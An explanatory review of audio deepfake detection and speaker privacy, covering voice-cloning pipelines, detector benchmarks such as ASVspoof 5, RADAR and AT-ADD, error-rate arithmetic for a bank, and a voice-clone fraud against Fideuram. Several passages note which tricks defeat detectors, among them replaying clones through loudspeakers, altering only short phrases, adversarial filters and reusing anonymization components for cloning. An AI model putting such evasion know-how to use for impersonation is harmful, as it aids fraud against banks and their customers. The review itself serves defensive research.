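# Detecting AI Voice Impersonation While Protecting Speaker Privacy

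## What is being detected, what is being hidden, and where can the two conflict?

AI voice impersonation is the use of software to produce speech that sounds like a particular person. Text-to-speech systems generate this speech from written words, while voice-conversion systems take someone else's speech and change the voice but keep the words. Both are generators. Spoofed speech is a generator's output presented as a real person's speech. Bona fide speech comes from a real person talking into a microphone. A detector scores a recording as bona fide or spoofed. Much of the literature calls detectors countermeasures because the first ones protected automatic speaker-recognition systems against attack.

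Research on speaker privacy uses the same kind of recording as detection research, but aims to let people use or publish speech without revealing who they are or, in some cases, what they said. *Speaker Privacy and Security in the Big Data Era* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats the two efforts as parts of one defence. Disguising published speech denies cloners a voice to copy, and detection limits the damage when they have copied one anyway. But both depend on fine acoustic detail, so removing detail for one purpose may remove what the other needs.

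Fraud using voice impersonation can involve large sums. In February 2026 Fideuram, a private bank in Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, sent about €95 million abroad, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). The fraudsters had combined a WhatsApp message in the name of Intesa's chief executive with the AI-generated voice of a well-known business lawyer. Fideuram's chairman believed the request and told the finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). About €36 million was still missing in September.

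In a more ordinary case, someone phones a bank, speaks in a customer's voice and asks for a transfer. The clerk has doubts, so the bank sends the recording to an outside company that runs a detector.

That recording contains the words, which in a banking call probably include a name and an account number. It also contains the rhythm and melody of the speech and the quality of the voice, which depends on the size and shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The microphone, the room and the compression on the phone line affect the signal too. If a generator made the voice, the recording may also contain spoofing artifacts, which are traces left by the generation process. The bank is paying for a judgement about those artifacts, but the company receives all the other information too.

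*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition for voice-disguising systems, lists age, gender, health, personality, ethnic origin and socio-economic status among the things speech can reveal besides identity. The thesis *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) reports that French and EU data-protection bodies regard speech as inherently biometric data under Article 4(14) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The rules for biometric data are stricter than those for ordinary personal data.

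*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial detector, concludes that a detector's decision should depend neither on the words nor on the speaker's identity, since using either would be unnecessary processing of personal data. It proposes testing whether accuracy stays the same across topics and demographic groups. This is a reasonable check on what drives the score, but it doesn't show what data the vendor receives, since accuracy could be identical on every topic even if the whole conversation were stored on its server.

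### How a generator produces a chosen voice

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) describes most mature commercial text-to-speech systems as a chain of components. The front-end determines how the text should be spoken, for instance by expanding "£1.99" to "one pound ninety-nine". The acoustic model then predicts how the speech should sound. Its output is often a mel spectrogram (a grid of numbers giving the energy in each frequency band at each moment) or, in the newest systems, a sequence of discrete codes called audio tokens.

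The last component is the vocoder, which produces the waveform, commonly 24,000 numbers for every second of speech. In systems that work with audio tokens, the decoder of a neural audio codec (a network for compressing sound) does this job instead.

The target's voice usually enters the system at the acoustic model. A designer can supply it as a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers a neural network uses to summarise a voice, or as a short sample for the model to continue. VALL-E, one of King's case studies, uses a three-second sample of the target's speech.

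Voice conversion instead starts with an encoder, in effect a speech recogniser, which extracts the linguistic content of what the fraudster said, often as probabilities over speech sounds, and discards as much of the fraudster's own voice as it can. A decoder combines that content with a representation of the target speaker, and a vocoder again makes the waveform. Pitch and timing carry information about both the sentence and the person speaking it, so some of the fraudster's voice tends to remain in the output.

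King traces the artifacts in generated speech to the vocoder's input, which is an acoustic model's prediction and deviates from anything a real recording would yield. These deviations affect the resulting waveform, audibly or not. If an engineer converts a real recording into the vocoder's input format and back, most listeners cannot hear the difference, but even this process leaves traces that software can detect.

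King cites CodecFake, a dataset for which Wu, Tseng and colleagues passed recordings of real people through several neural codecs. A detector trained on this dataset also performed well on speech from a text-to-speech system it had never encountered, which used a codec as its last stage. The codec-processed training examples contained only real speech that a codec had rebuilt, so the detector had evidently learned to detect codec processing rather than synthetic voices.

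### How a detector reaches a decision

Current detectors consist of a feature extractor followed by a classifier. Some extractors use a fixed formula to compute spectral features, such as constant-Q cepstral coefficients. These coefficients are a compact description of the spectrum, developed about a decade ago, and King considers them still useful. Other extractors are self-supervised models such as WavLM or XLS-R, which learn the regularities of speech from large amounts of unlabelled recordings, typically by predicting masked stretches. The detector then uses the model's internal representations as features.

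The classifier, trained on labelled examples of bona fide and spoofed speech, turns the features into a single score. The system accepts recordings that score above a chosen threshold as bona fide and flags those that score below it. Many of the best entries in recent competitions, including the ASVspoof series, use several extractors and classifiers and merge their scores.

This design lets the classifier use any feature that helped it sort the training examples, not just artifacts. Dar and Ross (2026) argue in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* that speaker identity is partly such a feature.

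### How a machine recognises a speaker

The bank might have a second automatic check, speaker verification, which tests whether a recording comes from the person the caller claims to be. It needs enrolment: the bank stores a sample of the customer's real voice, or an embedding computed from one. When a call comes in, the system computes an embedding *b* of the new recording and compares it with the stored embedding *a*, usually by cosine similarity,

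cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is high when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A threshold again turns the similarity into a yes or a no. The networks that compute these embeddings learn to tell speakers apart from short clips, so they lean on low-level cues to the vocal tract, and King cautions that they capture little of a person's accent or habits of intonation.

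A good voice clone reproduces the cues that verification relies on. In *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021) report a verification system that erred 2.5% of the time when impostors used their own voices. The error rate rose above 50% against the most effective synthetic and converted voices. They warn that the higher figure overstates the everyday danger because it ignores how rare such attacks are among real calls.

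Newer systems still have this weakness. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes tests of commercial verification platforms against open-source cloning models that need only a few minutes of the target's speech, and concludes that verification is a partial defence. Verification compares two voices, so a bank also needs a detector to look for signs that a machine made one of them.

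### How software disguises a speaker

Voice anonymization changes a recording so that it no longer sounds like its speaker but keeps the words. The new voice belongs to a pseudo-speaker, ideally one that matches no real person. *NTU-NPU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024), which describes a competition entry, sets out a typical procedure: transcribe the sounds of the speech, extract the speaker embedding, replace it with an artificial one, and synthesise the speech again.

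Tomashenko and colleagues describe this procedure in detail, which served as one of the competition's reference systems. Besides the transcript and the embedding, the software measures the pitch, energy and duration of each speech sound. A second network generates an artificial embedding, whose cosine distance from the original must exceed 0.3. Because pitch and energy also reveal who is speaking, the software multiplies their values for each sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. It then passes the altered description of the speech to the acoustic model FastSpeech 2 and the vocoder HiFi-GAN.

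FastSpeech 2 and HiFi-GAN are standard text-to-speech components. According to King's history of the field, in the early 2020s FastSpeech 2 was one of the two dominant acoustic models and HiFi-GAN was the most popular vocoder. Another of the reference systems takes its central component from Bark, a publicly available text-to-speech model. An impersonator could assemble the same parts, replace the artificial embedding with the customer's, and run the last step unchanged.

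Anonymization does not strictly need any of this, and one reference system uses no neural networks. It analyses each short frame of speech into resonances, the frequency peaks that give a voice much of its character, and expresses each one as an angle φ between 0 and π. It then replaces φ with φ^α, drawing α at random between 0.5 and 0.9 for each recording, and rebuilds the frame. This moves every resonance towards 1 radian, which is about 2.5 kHz at the system's sampling rate. With α = 0.8, for example, a resonance at 1,020 Hz moves up to about 1,220 Hz. But King reports that in the first VoicePrivacy competition, in 2020, systems that resynthesised the speech, using machinery shared with impersonation, gave better privacy than signal processing of this sort.

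*A Tandem Framework Balancing Privacy and Security for Voice User Interfaces* (2021) asks whether privacy and security conflict in principle, since the same technique can hide a speaker from a verification system or imitate a speaker to it. The output voice does not always distinguish the two uses. Impersonation produces a real target's voice and anonymization can produce an invented person's, but some anonymization systems pick a real individual from a database as the replacement voice, and King classes the result as impersonation.

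Speech is labeled as spoofed when a machine produced it and someone presents it as a real person's. A detector can look for signs that a machine produced the speech, but the waveform contains no evidence of how the sender presented it. The detector may therefore be unable to tell a journalist's source using a disguised voice from a fraudster using a cloned one.

### What an equal error rate means

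Detectors and anonymizers are also both evaluated by the equal error rate (EER), which is easy to misread. For a detector with threshold θ, FA(θ) is the share of spoofed recordings that it accepts as bona fide, and FR(θ) is the share of bona fide recordings that it rejects. Raising θ lowers FA and raises FR. The EER is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. For example, if a detector misjudges 50 of 1,000 bona fide recordings and 50 of 1,000 spoofed ones at the same threshold, its EER is 5%.

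Even with a 5% EER, most of the detector's alarms can be false if few calls are spoofed. If the bank receives 10,000 calls and 10 are spoofed, the detector would flag nine or ten of the fakes and about 500 genuine customers at the same threshold, so roughly one alarm in fifty would be correct. A bank would probably choose a threshold that flags fewer genuine customers and accept that more fakes get through. Bonastre and colleagues concede that international standards deprecate the EER, but defend it as a compact summary of how well a system tells two classes apart.

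For anonymization, a higher EER is better because it measures the errors of a privacy attacker, a person or program that tries to identify the speaker from the disguised speech. In the baseline set-up of *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), the attacker has enrolment recordings of a known person, anonymizes them with the same software, averages their embeddings and compares the average with the embedding of the disguised recording. An EER of 5%, which is respectable for a detector, is poor for an anonymizer because the attacker can usually tell whether the speaker is the same. The anonymizer's designer wants an EER of 50%, at which the attacker does no better than chance.

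A high equal error rate (EER) also depends on the attacker. Bonastre and colleagues describe an anonymizer that raised the EER of an ordinary verification system from about 1% to 52%. When they retrained the same system on anonymized speech, the EER fell to 10.7%.

### Four things that go by the name of privacy

In the bank's case, "protecting the speaker's privacy" could mean hiding the caller from the detection company, but papers use "privacy" for at least four aims, which differ in what is hidden and from whom.

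| Aim | Who must not learn it | What they must not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the speaker from the detection service | The company that runs the detector | Whose voice is in the recording |
| Hiding the words from the detection service | The company that runs the detector | What the caller and the clerk said |
| Publishing speech in a disguised voice | Anyone who hears or downloads the speech | Who the speaker is (the words are meant to be public) |
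| Not handing over a stored voice sample | The bank or company that would keep it, and anyone who breaks into its database | A reusable sample or embedding of the person's real voice |

Tomashenko and colleagues point out that hiding a speaker's voice does not guarantee privacy if the speech itself reveals a name or location. For example, even if a bank disguises a caller's voice perfectly, the caller still gives a name and account number. Scrambling the words may also leave the voice quite recognisable.

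The privacy aims also conflict with detection at different points. Suppose the bank anonymizes a recording to hide the caller's identity before sending it out for detection. If the anonymizer ends in a vocoder, it rebuilds the entire waveform and leaves the same kind of traces in genuine and cloned recordings. A cloned recording also keeps whatever traces survive from the fraudster's vocoder, but the detector has lost some of the contrast it needs and may well flag both. The bank could avoid this by running the detector on its own computers, or by sending features that reveal less than the audio does. Hiding the words raises a similar but milder concern, because a method that garbles speech need not resynthesise the voice.

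When someone publishes speech in a disguised voice, the disguise has already concealed the speaker's voice before any detector runs. A detector that labels the speech machine-made is right about the signal, but the speaker is harmed if a platform or newsroom treats that label as proof of fraud.

With stored samples, by contrast, the detector might benefit from more information about the customer. Keeping only an embedding, which is a list of numbers, may not fully protect the customer's voice. King thinks an embedding is not enough to reconstruct a person's voice by itself, but is enough to steer a generator that can already produce that voice or a similar one.

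## How well do detectors recognise speech from generators they were not trained on?

Many fakes will come from generators released after a detector's developers collected their training data. To test how well a detector handles unfamiliar generators, researchers leave some out of training and measure how well it recognises speech from them. Much of the public evidence comes from ASVspoof, a series of competitions named after automatic speaker verification, and from newer tests that build on it.

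### The ASVspoof challenges

ASVspoof began in 2015 with text-to-speech and voice conversion. The 2017 edition turned to replay, in which an attacker plays a recording through a loudspeaker (*ASVspoof 2021*, 2022). The 2019 edition added speech from deep neural networks such as WaveNet and Tacotron. Its "logical access" set simulates an attacker feeding spoofed speech straight into a phone system. The set holds 121,461 clips from 107 speakers and 19 generators, according to *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer benchmark. Developers still train detectors on the 2019 set. The 2021 edition added the effects of transmission and compression, and a task modelled on fakes posted to social media.

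The genuine speech in these editions came mostly from VCTK, a set of recordings of about 100 speakers in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes. *ASVspoof 2021* says clean data is acceptable for basic research but warns that prolonged use of it could shape the detectors people build.

For the fifth edition of ASVspoof, the organisers switched to crowdsourced English audiobook recordings by 1,922 readers, each with their own microphone and room. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe the new data in *ASVspoof 5*. It includes 32 attacks. Each attack is one generator, sometimes with further processing of its output. No speaker or attack appears in more than one part of the data.

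| Part of ASVspoof 5 | Speakers | Bona fide clips | Spoofed clips | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation (detection task) | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

Two groups of contributors made the attacks. The first built text-to-speech systems, and the organisers used the output to train stand-in detectors. The second cloned voices, tested the clones against those detectors, and adjusted the generators accordingly. In earlier editions, the organisers only confirmed that the fakes deceived a speaker-verification system.

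Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also use adversarial filters, which alter spoofed speech to mislead detectors (Malafide) or speaker verification systems (Malacopula). The organisers also put part of the evaluation speech, both bona fide and spoofed, through codecs ranging from MP3 and telephone compression to Encodec, a neural codec. The training and development sets contain no such processing. The organisers also cut the silence at both ends of each evaluation clip, which removed a cue that older detectors had relied on.

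According to the organisers' list, seven of the 16 evaluation attacks are modified versions of development-set systems, for example with a different vocoder, added noise or an adversarial filter. Entrants could consult the development set while tuning their detectors, so these seven were more familiar to them than a generator from an unknown source would be.

Entrants competed under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they could train only on the ASVspoof 5 training set. In the open condition, they could also use other data and pretrained self-supervised models, as long as nothing overlapped with the evaluation speakers or recordings.

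### Which attacks and codecs were hardest

In a second paper titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) analyse the entries of 53 teams. The best closed-condition entry had an EER of 8.61% and the best open-condition entry had an EER of 2.59%. The better of the organisers' two reference detectors, a network called AASIST, had an EER of 29.12%, although it had been competitive on earlier ASVspoof data.

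Pretraining on large amounts of real speech accounts for much of the gap between the closed and open conditions. One team, T47, used no pretrained model in either condition and scored 9.18% in both, which ranked second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

The official ranking uses a detection cost instead of the EER. In terms of the false-rejection rate FR(θ) and the false-acceptance rate FA(θ), the cost is

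DCF(θ) = 1.9 · FR(θ) + FA(θ).

The factor 1.9 assumes that one recording in 20 is spoofed and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real speaker. Bona fide recordings are then 19 times as common as spoofed ones, and dividing 19 by 10 gives 1.9. The minimum cost, minDCF, is the lowest value at any threshold. It is 0 for a perfect detector, while accepting every recording gives a cost of 1.

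In the closed condition, the hardest attack for the better half of the entries to detect was MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech. Two recent voice-cloning systems were the easiest. All eight training attacks were neural text-to-speech systems, so nothing in training resembled speech assembled from real snippets, which probably explains the result. In the open condition, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks. The hardest, with a minDCF of 0.33, was a publicly released copy of YourTTS, which clones a voice from a short sample.

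Adversarial filters made detection harder in both conditions, but much less so for detectors built on pretrained models. The Malafide filter made an otherwise easy text-to-speech attack much harder to detect. However, the winning entry in the closed condition did better on two of the attacks that included Malacopula, another such filter.

Encodec was the hardest codec, whether applied alone or after MP3. Telephone-bandwidth codecs were the next hardest, and wideband codecs such as ordinary MP3 were the easiest. In the closed condition, the winner had a minDCF of 0.35 on Encodec speech and the runner-up had 0.55. In the open condition, the median minDCF for the better half of entries was 0.26 on Encodec and below 0.2 on everything else.

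ASVspoof 5 labels a real recording as bona fide even after a neural codec such as Encodec has rebuilt its waveform. Wang and colleagues concede that such a recording may contain the same kind of traces as a vocoder's output, and that neural speech enhancement may have a similar effect. A detector that responds to those traces will reject some genuine speakers. The organisers think the definition of spoofed speech needs to change as neural processing of real speech becomes more common.

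### Good challenge scores did not transfer

After the challenge, Wang and colleagues (2026) invited the five best open-condition teams to run their detectors on other corpora. The teams ranked second to fifth accepted. Each test had 3,000 bona fide and 3,000 spoofed clips. One corpus, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video sites. The table gives each team's EER in per cent.

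| Test set | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

Error rates on the 2019 data were roughly four to six times those on ASVspoof 5. The 2015 and 2019 fakes come from older generators, so progress in speech generation cannot be the reason. The detectors had trouble with unfamiliar speech, whether or not it was more convincing. T43 was the best of the four on In-the-Wild and the worst on ASVspoof 2019, so a team's rank on one corpus was a poor guide to its rank on another.

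These figures may even overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The EER threshold can differ between test sets, but a bank has to choose a threshold before it knows which calls are fake.

Transfer from older to newer data is also poor. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) trained a detector on ASVspoof 2019. Its equal error rate was 0.95% on that edition's test set and 10.90% on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set.

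Not every detector trained on ASVspoof 5 loses as much accuracy as these four. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (Dao, Matrouf and colleagues, 2026) compares the four teams' results with those of a detector trained to suppress speaker identity. That detector had an EER of 5.2% on both ASVspoof 5 and ASVspoof 2019, and 2.3% on In-the-Wild. Even without the suppression step, it had an EER of 9.5% on ASVspoof 2019 and 4.3% on In-the-Wild, better than any of the four challenge entries. The comparison is loose because the detectors may not have scored the same clips, but it suggests that some of the challenge entries' losses came from tuning for one competition rather than from the limits of the training data.

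The ordinary version still had an EER of about 30% on a corpus of codec-based fakes. Wang and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they trained one detector on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets and tested it on 14 sets. The EER on the pooled test sets ranged from 12.65%, after training on the 2015 and ASVspoof 5 data, to 25.95%. The best version reached 2.0% on In-the-Wild, but no version got below 21% on codec-based fakes.

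In-the-Wild has become a weak test of how well detectors work on real-world speech. A detector's result can depend largely on the pretrained model it starts from. When Lopez and colleagues trained detectors on ASVspoof 2019 alone, the one built on a 300-million-parameter XLS-R model had an equal error rate (EER) of 13.4% on In-the-Wild. The EER was 4.8% with a billion-parameter version of XLS-R and 25.7% with the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper.

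### Unfamiliar generators or unfamiliar recordings?

A detector may do badly on a new corpus because the generators are unfamiliar, or because the microphones, rooms and compression are different. These usually change along with the generators, and they affect the bona fide speech too.

Lopez and colleagues trained a detector on ASVspoof 2019 plus their own recordings, many of them resynthesised with 28 public vocoders. It had an EER of 2.12% on In-the-Wild but 19.26% on ASVspoof 5. The detector was almost perfectly accurate on every attack in ASVspoof 5. Its errors were on real speech, and the researchers attributed them to codec compression, which was extreme in some cases.

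Lopez and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing the real speech as the only part of the test set that went through codecs, since the organisers state that they processed both classes. This does not affect the finding that the errors fell on bona fide speech. The vocoder training may have contributed to these errors. A detector trained in the same way but without the extra recordings had an EER of 11.87% on ASVspoof 5. Learning to recognise the traces of 28 vocoders could well make a detector more likely to misclassify real speech that Encodec has rebuilt, although Lopez and colleagues did not test this.

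Retraining on ASVspoof 5's own training set brought the EER down to 7.68%. Adding examples compressed with Encodec, the codec that had caused the most trouble, lowered it only to 7.58%. Adding random noise, simulated room echo and other signal distortions lowered it to 3.57%.

Results from a later system support this. Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, kept a pretrained model of about 600 million parameters fixed and trained only about 7 million additional ones. Their detector had an EER of 0.24% on the ASVspoof 5 development set and 3.60% on the evaluation set. The attacks in both sets are absent from the training set, so novelty alone cannot explain the fifteenfold increase. Some of the evaluation attacks may be harder to detect, but the evaluation set is also the only one with codecs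 and adversarial filters. The 3.60% is not comparable with the challenge winner's 2.59%, because Farhadipour and colleagues used the speaker-verification version of the evaluation set, which leaves out Encodec and MP3.

### RADAR and AT-ADD

Two competitions in 2026 tested detectors on newer generators and degraded recordings. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 102,726 clips in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The fakes came from ten text-to-speech systems, including commercial services from ElevenLabs and OpenAI and downloadable models such as Qwen3-TTS. The organisers then put real and fake clips through a chain of random changes, such as trimmed silence, echo, background music, sound effects, compression and simulated streaming dropouts.

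The top four teams had EERs of 5.10%, 5.67%, 8.04% and 9.05%. The organisers' reference detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 42.6%, not far from guessing. It combines a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model with AASIST, a design that many researchers still use as a baseline.

RADAR does not isolate the effect of unseen generators. Teams could train on any public data outside the development set, and some may have used speech from the same ten systems. The published results are not broken down by generator, language or distortion. They do show how much a team's rank can change between two sets of recordings. The team that ranked first on the English development data with 1.27% came second in the final evaluation, while another rose from tenth place with 16.03% to third with 8.04%.

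AT-ADD restricts training data more. Entrants in its speech track could train only on speech supplied by Xie and colleagues, though they could start from general-purpose pretrained models. The fakes in the training and development sets come from the same 20 generators. The evaluation set adds fakes from 25 new generators and two kinds of replayed fakes. Its real speech includes recordings from phones, cars and smart glasses.

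Scores are macro-F1 percentages. For each class, real and fake, F1 is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

- **Precision:** the share of clips given that label that deserve it.
- **Recall:** the share of clips in the class that receive the label.

Macro-F1 averages the two F1 values, and a perfect score is 100%. Entrants submitted final decisions, so a badly chosen threshold lowered their scores, just as it would cause errors for a bank using a detector.

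The strongest reference detector, a fine-tuned XLS-R model with AASIST, scored 99.70% on the development set, which used generators from its training data, and 76.73% on the evaluation set. The winning entry scored 90.71% on the evaluation set, and the next two scored about 86.7% and 86.6%. The leading teams trained their detectors with simulated noise, echo and other distortions. The winner also averaged the scores of three detectors.

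The top five entries had little trouble detecting fakes from most of the new generators. The main exception was BigVGAN, a vocoder, whose fakes they caught only 72.84% of the time on average. The next lowest rates were for the two replay conditions, at 83.18% and 86.69%.

It is surprising that BigVGAN's fakes are hard to detect, because a text-to-speech system that used it as its last stage was one of the two easiest attacks to detect in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5. The difference is probably due to the vocoder's input. In AT-ADD, BigVGAN appears on its own, so its fakes are most likely real recordings turned into spectrograms and back into audio. If King is right that artifacts arise mainly because an acoustic model's prediction deviates from real speech, a vocoder working from a real recording leaves few artifacts to detect. A resynthesised recording of a real caller is also not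 much of an impersonation, so this weakness probably matters less to a bank than the replay results do.

The entries had at least as much trouble with real speech as with fakes. On the 3D-Speaker collection of recordings, even the entry with the highest recall for real speech labelled a fifth of it fake. The fifth-placed entry correctly identified only 16.71% of it. That entry caught fakes very well, but largely by tending to label anything recorded in unfamiliar conditions as fake.

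The speech in AT-ADD covers 96 languages. The top five entries averaged a macro-F1 of 81.66% on languages with fewer than 100 clips in the training and development data and 86.83% on those with at least 1,000. The winning entry scored less than two points lower on the first group than on the second, so having few examples of a language need not greatly reduce performance.

### Near-perfect scores on ASVspoof 5

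Commercial detectors now do far better on ASVspoof 5 than the challenge entries did. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report that the detector their company sells had an EER of 0.14% and made 521 errors on 680,774 recordings. They also cite Speech DF Arena, a public leaderboard covering 14 datasets, where the ASVspoof 5 figures for four other commercial systems range from 0.38% to 0.79%, with Resemble's DETECT-3B Omni at 0.45%. The leaderboard does not specify which of the evaluation recordings it uses, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little.

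How well such a score predicts performance on new generators depends on the training data. Selvarajan and colleagues stress that ARCAS was not tuned for a particular benchmark, but it could still have been trained on the public ASVspoof 5 training set or on speech from the generators in the evaluation set. Commercial developers do not have to follow the rules on overlap between training and evaluation data that applied to the challenge teams.

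Other results make it unlikely that ARCAS merely learned one corpus. It reached 99.93% accuracy on Podonos, a leaderboard of recent voice-cloning audio with private labels, and an EER of 0.23% on SpeechFake, whose test lists include 31 generators and 13 languages. For the best systems, detecting fully synthetic speech in clean files now seems close to a solved problem, even across many generators.

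The performance is much worse on other kinds of recordings:

| Test of ARCAS 290M | Fakes caught | Real speech accepted | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.94% | 99.84% | 0.14% |
| EchoFake, original audio | 99.84% | 99.94% | 0.15% |
| EchoFake, after replay | 57.62% | 99.37% | 16.29% |
| ML-ITW, social media in 14 languages | 78.84% | 95.74% | 11.05% |

EchoFake provides an unusually clean comparison of original and replayed audio. It includes real speech and the output of recent cloning systems, both played through loudspeakers and re-recorded on phones, laptops and earbuds. A fraudster who holds a phone to a laptop speaker produces roughly this kind of recording. ARCAS detected almost all of the original cloned speech, but after replay it missed more than two in five clips from the same types of generator.

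ML-ITW contains clips of 180 public figures from seven social platforms, and Selvarajan and colleagues state that the model was not trained on it. They report that the lowest EER of any published detector on this set had been 27.65%, so 11.05% is a large improvement. The EER ranged from 2.4% for Spanish to 28.7% for Portuguese. The generators behind these clips are unknown, and many clips also contain music, noise or edits, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar synthesis.

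ShiftySpeech, another test set, separates these factors better because it uses the same 12 vocoders on real speech from several sources. ARCAS had an EER of 0.02% on Japanese read speech, 0.38% on audiobooks and 5.42% on speech from YouTube. Since the vocoders were the same, the source recordings must account for most of the difference.

Some generators remain difficult to detect. ARCAS missed 302 fakes in the open condition of ASVspoof 5, and 146 of them came from YourTTS, the hardest attack there. On SpeechFake, 635 of ARCAS's 665 misses were BigVGAN resyntheses. In CodecFake+, a benchmark of codec-based speech, real speech rebuilt by a neural codec counts as fake. ARCAS accepted as real about a third of the recordings rebuilt by one version of the codec DAC.

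Short edits are a separate weakness. On LlamaPartialSpoof, where generated phrases replace part of a real recording, ARCAS detected 99.97% of entirely fake clips but only 4% of clips that were less than a tenth fake. ARCAS gives one result for the whole file, and the genuine speech outweighs the altered phrase. It would probably miss a recorded payment instruction in which someone had changed only the amount.

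### What the error rates mean when fakes are rare

In the earlier example, 10 of a bank's 10,000 calls were fake, and about one alarm in fifty was correct. If 100 of the calls are fake, a detector that misclassifies 5% of fake calls and 5% of genuine ones catches 95 fakes and flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine calls, so 16% of its alarms are correct.

More generally, if a share *p* of calls is fake, the detector catches a share *r* of the fakes and it wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine callers, the share of correct alarms is

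*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table repeats the calculation for the bank's 10,000 calls using several of the measured error rates, to show how much the result depends on the choice of test corpus. It assumes that the calls resemble the test recordings.

| Error rates taken from | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine callers flagged, of 9,900 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% example | 95 | 495 | 16% |
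| ARCAS on ASVspoof 5 | 100 | 16 | 86% |
| ARCAS on replayed EchoFake speech | 58 | 62 | 48% |
| ARCAS on ML-ITW | 79 | 422 | 16% |
| T27 on ASVspoof 2019 | 83 | 1,716 | 5% |

The bank could reasonably put every flagged caller through extra checks if the ASVspoof 5 figures applied, but with the ML-ITW figures, doing so would inconvenience more than 400 customers and still miss 21 fakes.

The bank must also set its threshold in advance, and a detector that separates real from fake speech well can still fail at this step. The ASVspoof 5 organisers set a threshold of −log 1.9, or about −0.64, on the assumption that scores were log-likelihood ratios. A log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the speech is bona fide than if it is spoofed. The winning open-condition entry, T45, produced scores between 0 and 1, all above the threshold, so it accepted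 every recording. Wang and colleagues (2026) largely corrected this by converting each score *y* to log(*y*/(1 − *y*)). T27 did not need this correction because its scores had been calibrated beforehand.

Recalibrating a detector will not help it catch fakes that it confidently scores as real. ARCAS scores each recording's likelihood of being fake from 0 to 1, and the fakes it missed on ML-ITW had a median score of 0.007. To catch half of them, the bank would have to flag every recording that scored above 0.007, including any from genuine callers.

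## Do detectors judge the recording or the speaker?

Training rewards a detector for giving the right label, whatever cue it uses. Suppose a training set contains real recordings of Anna but no clones of her, and clones of Ben but no real recordings of him. A detector that can tell Anna's voice from Ben's will label every training clip correctly without detecting any trace of synthesis. It will then accept a clone of Anna as real and reject a real recording of Ben as fake.

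Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to whether speech is spoofed. *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023) also uses the name "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

A detector that had learned to recognize particular voices would keep flagging the same bank customers, those whose voices resemble ones that appeared only as fakes in its training data. It would also lose accuracy if the bank hid the caller's identity before sending the recording out.

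### Voices and labels in the training data

Dao and colleagues built their speaker-suppressing detector because they suspected a shortcut of this kind in ASVspoof 5. To look for it, they trained a network to recognise the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2, a large collection of real speech, and used the network to compute a speaker embedding for each clip in the ASVspoof 5 training set. They then used the K-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into 32 clusters of similar voices.

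The bona fide clips sat in a small number of clusters, and most clusters contained only spoofed speech. If voice and label were unrelated, every cluster would contain roughly the same mix as the whole set, about one bona fide clip in ten. In the ASVspoof 2019 training set, many more clusters were mixed, although some were still purely spoofed.

The choice of speakers is a more likely reason for this difference than the balance of the two classes, which is nearly the same in both training sets. Bona fide clips make up 10.3% of the ASVspoof 5 training set, by Wang and colleagues' counts, and 10.2% of the 2019 one, by the counts in *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification* (2022). In the 2019 data, the generators imitated the same 20 people who supplied the real training speech. Dao and colleagues argue that dataset builders often generate a person's voice without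 including real recordings of that person, as is the case for Anna and Ben.

But their analysis counts clusters rather than people, so it doesn't show how many of the 400 training speakers in ASVspoof 5 occur in only one class. Wang and colleagues took the bona fide training clips and the material for the training-set generators from the same pool of audiobook readers, so many speakers could occur in both classes. A simple tally of the speaker labels would show how many do.

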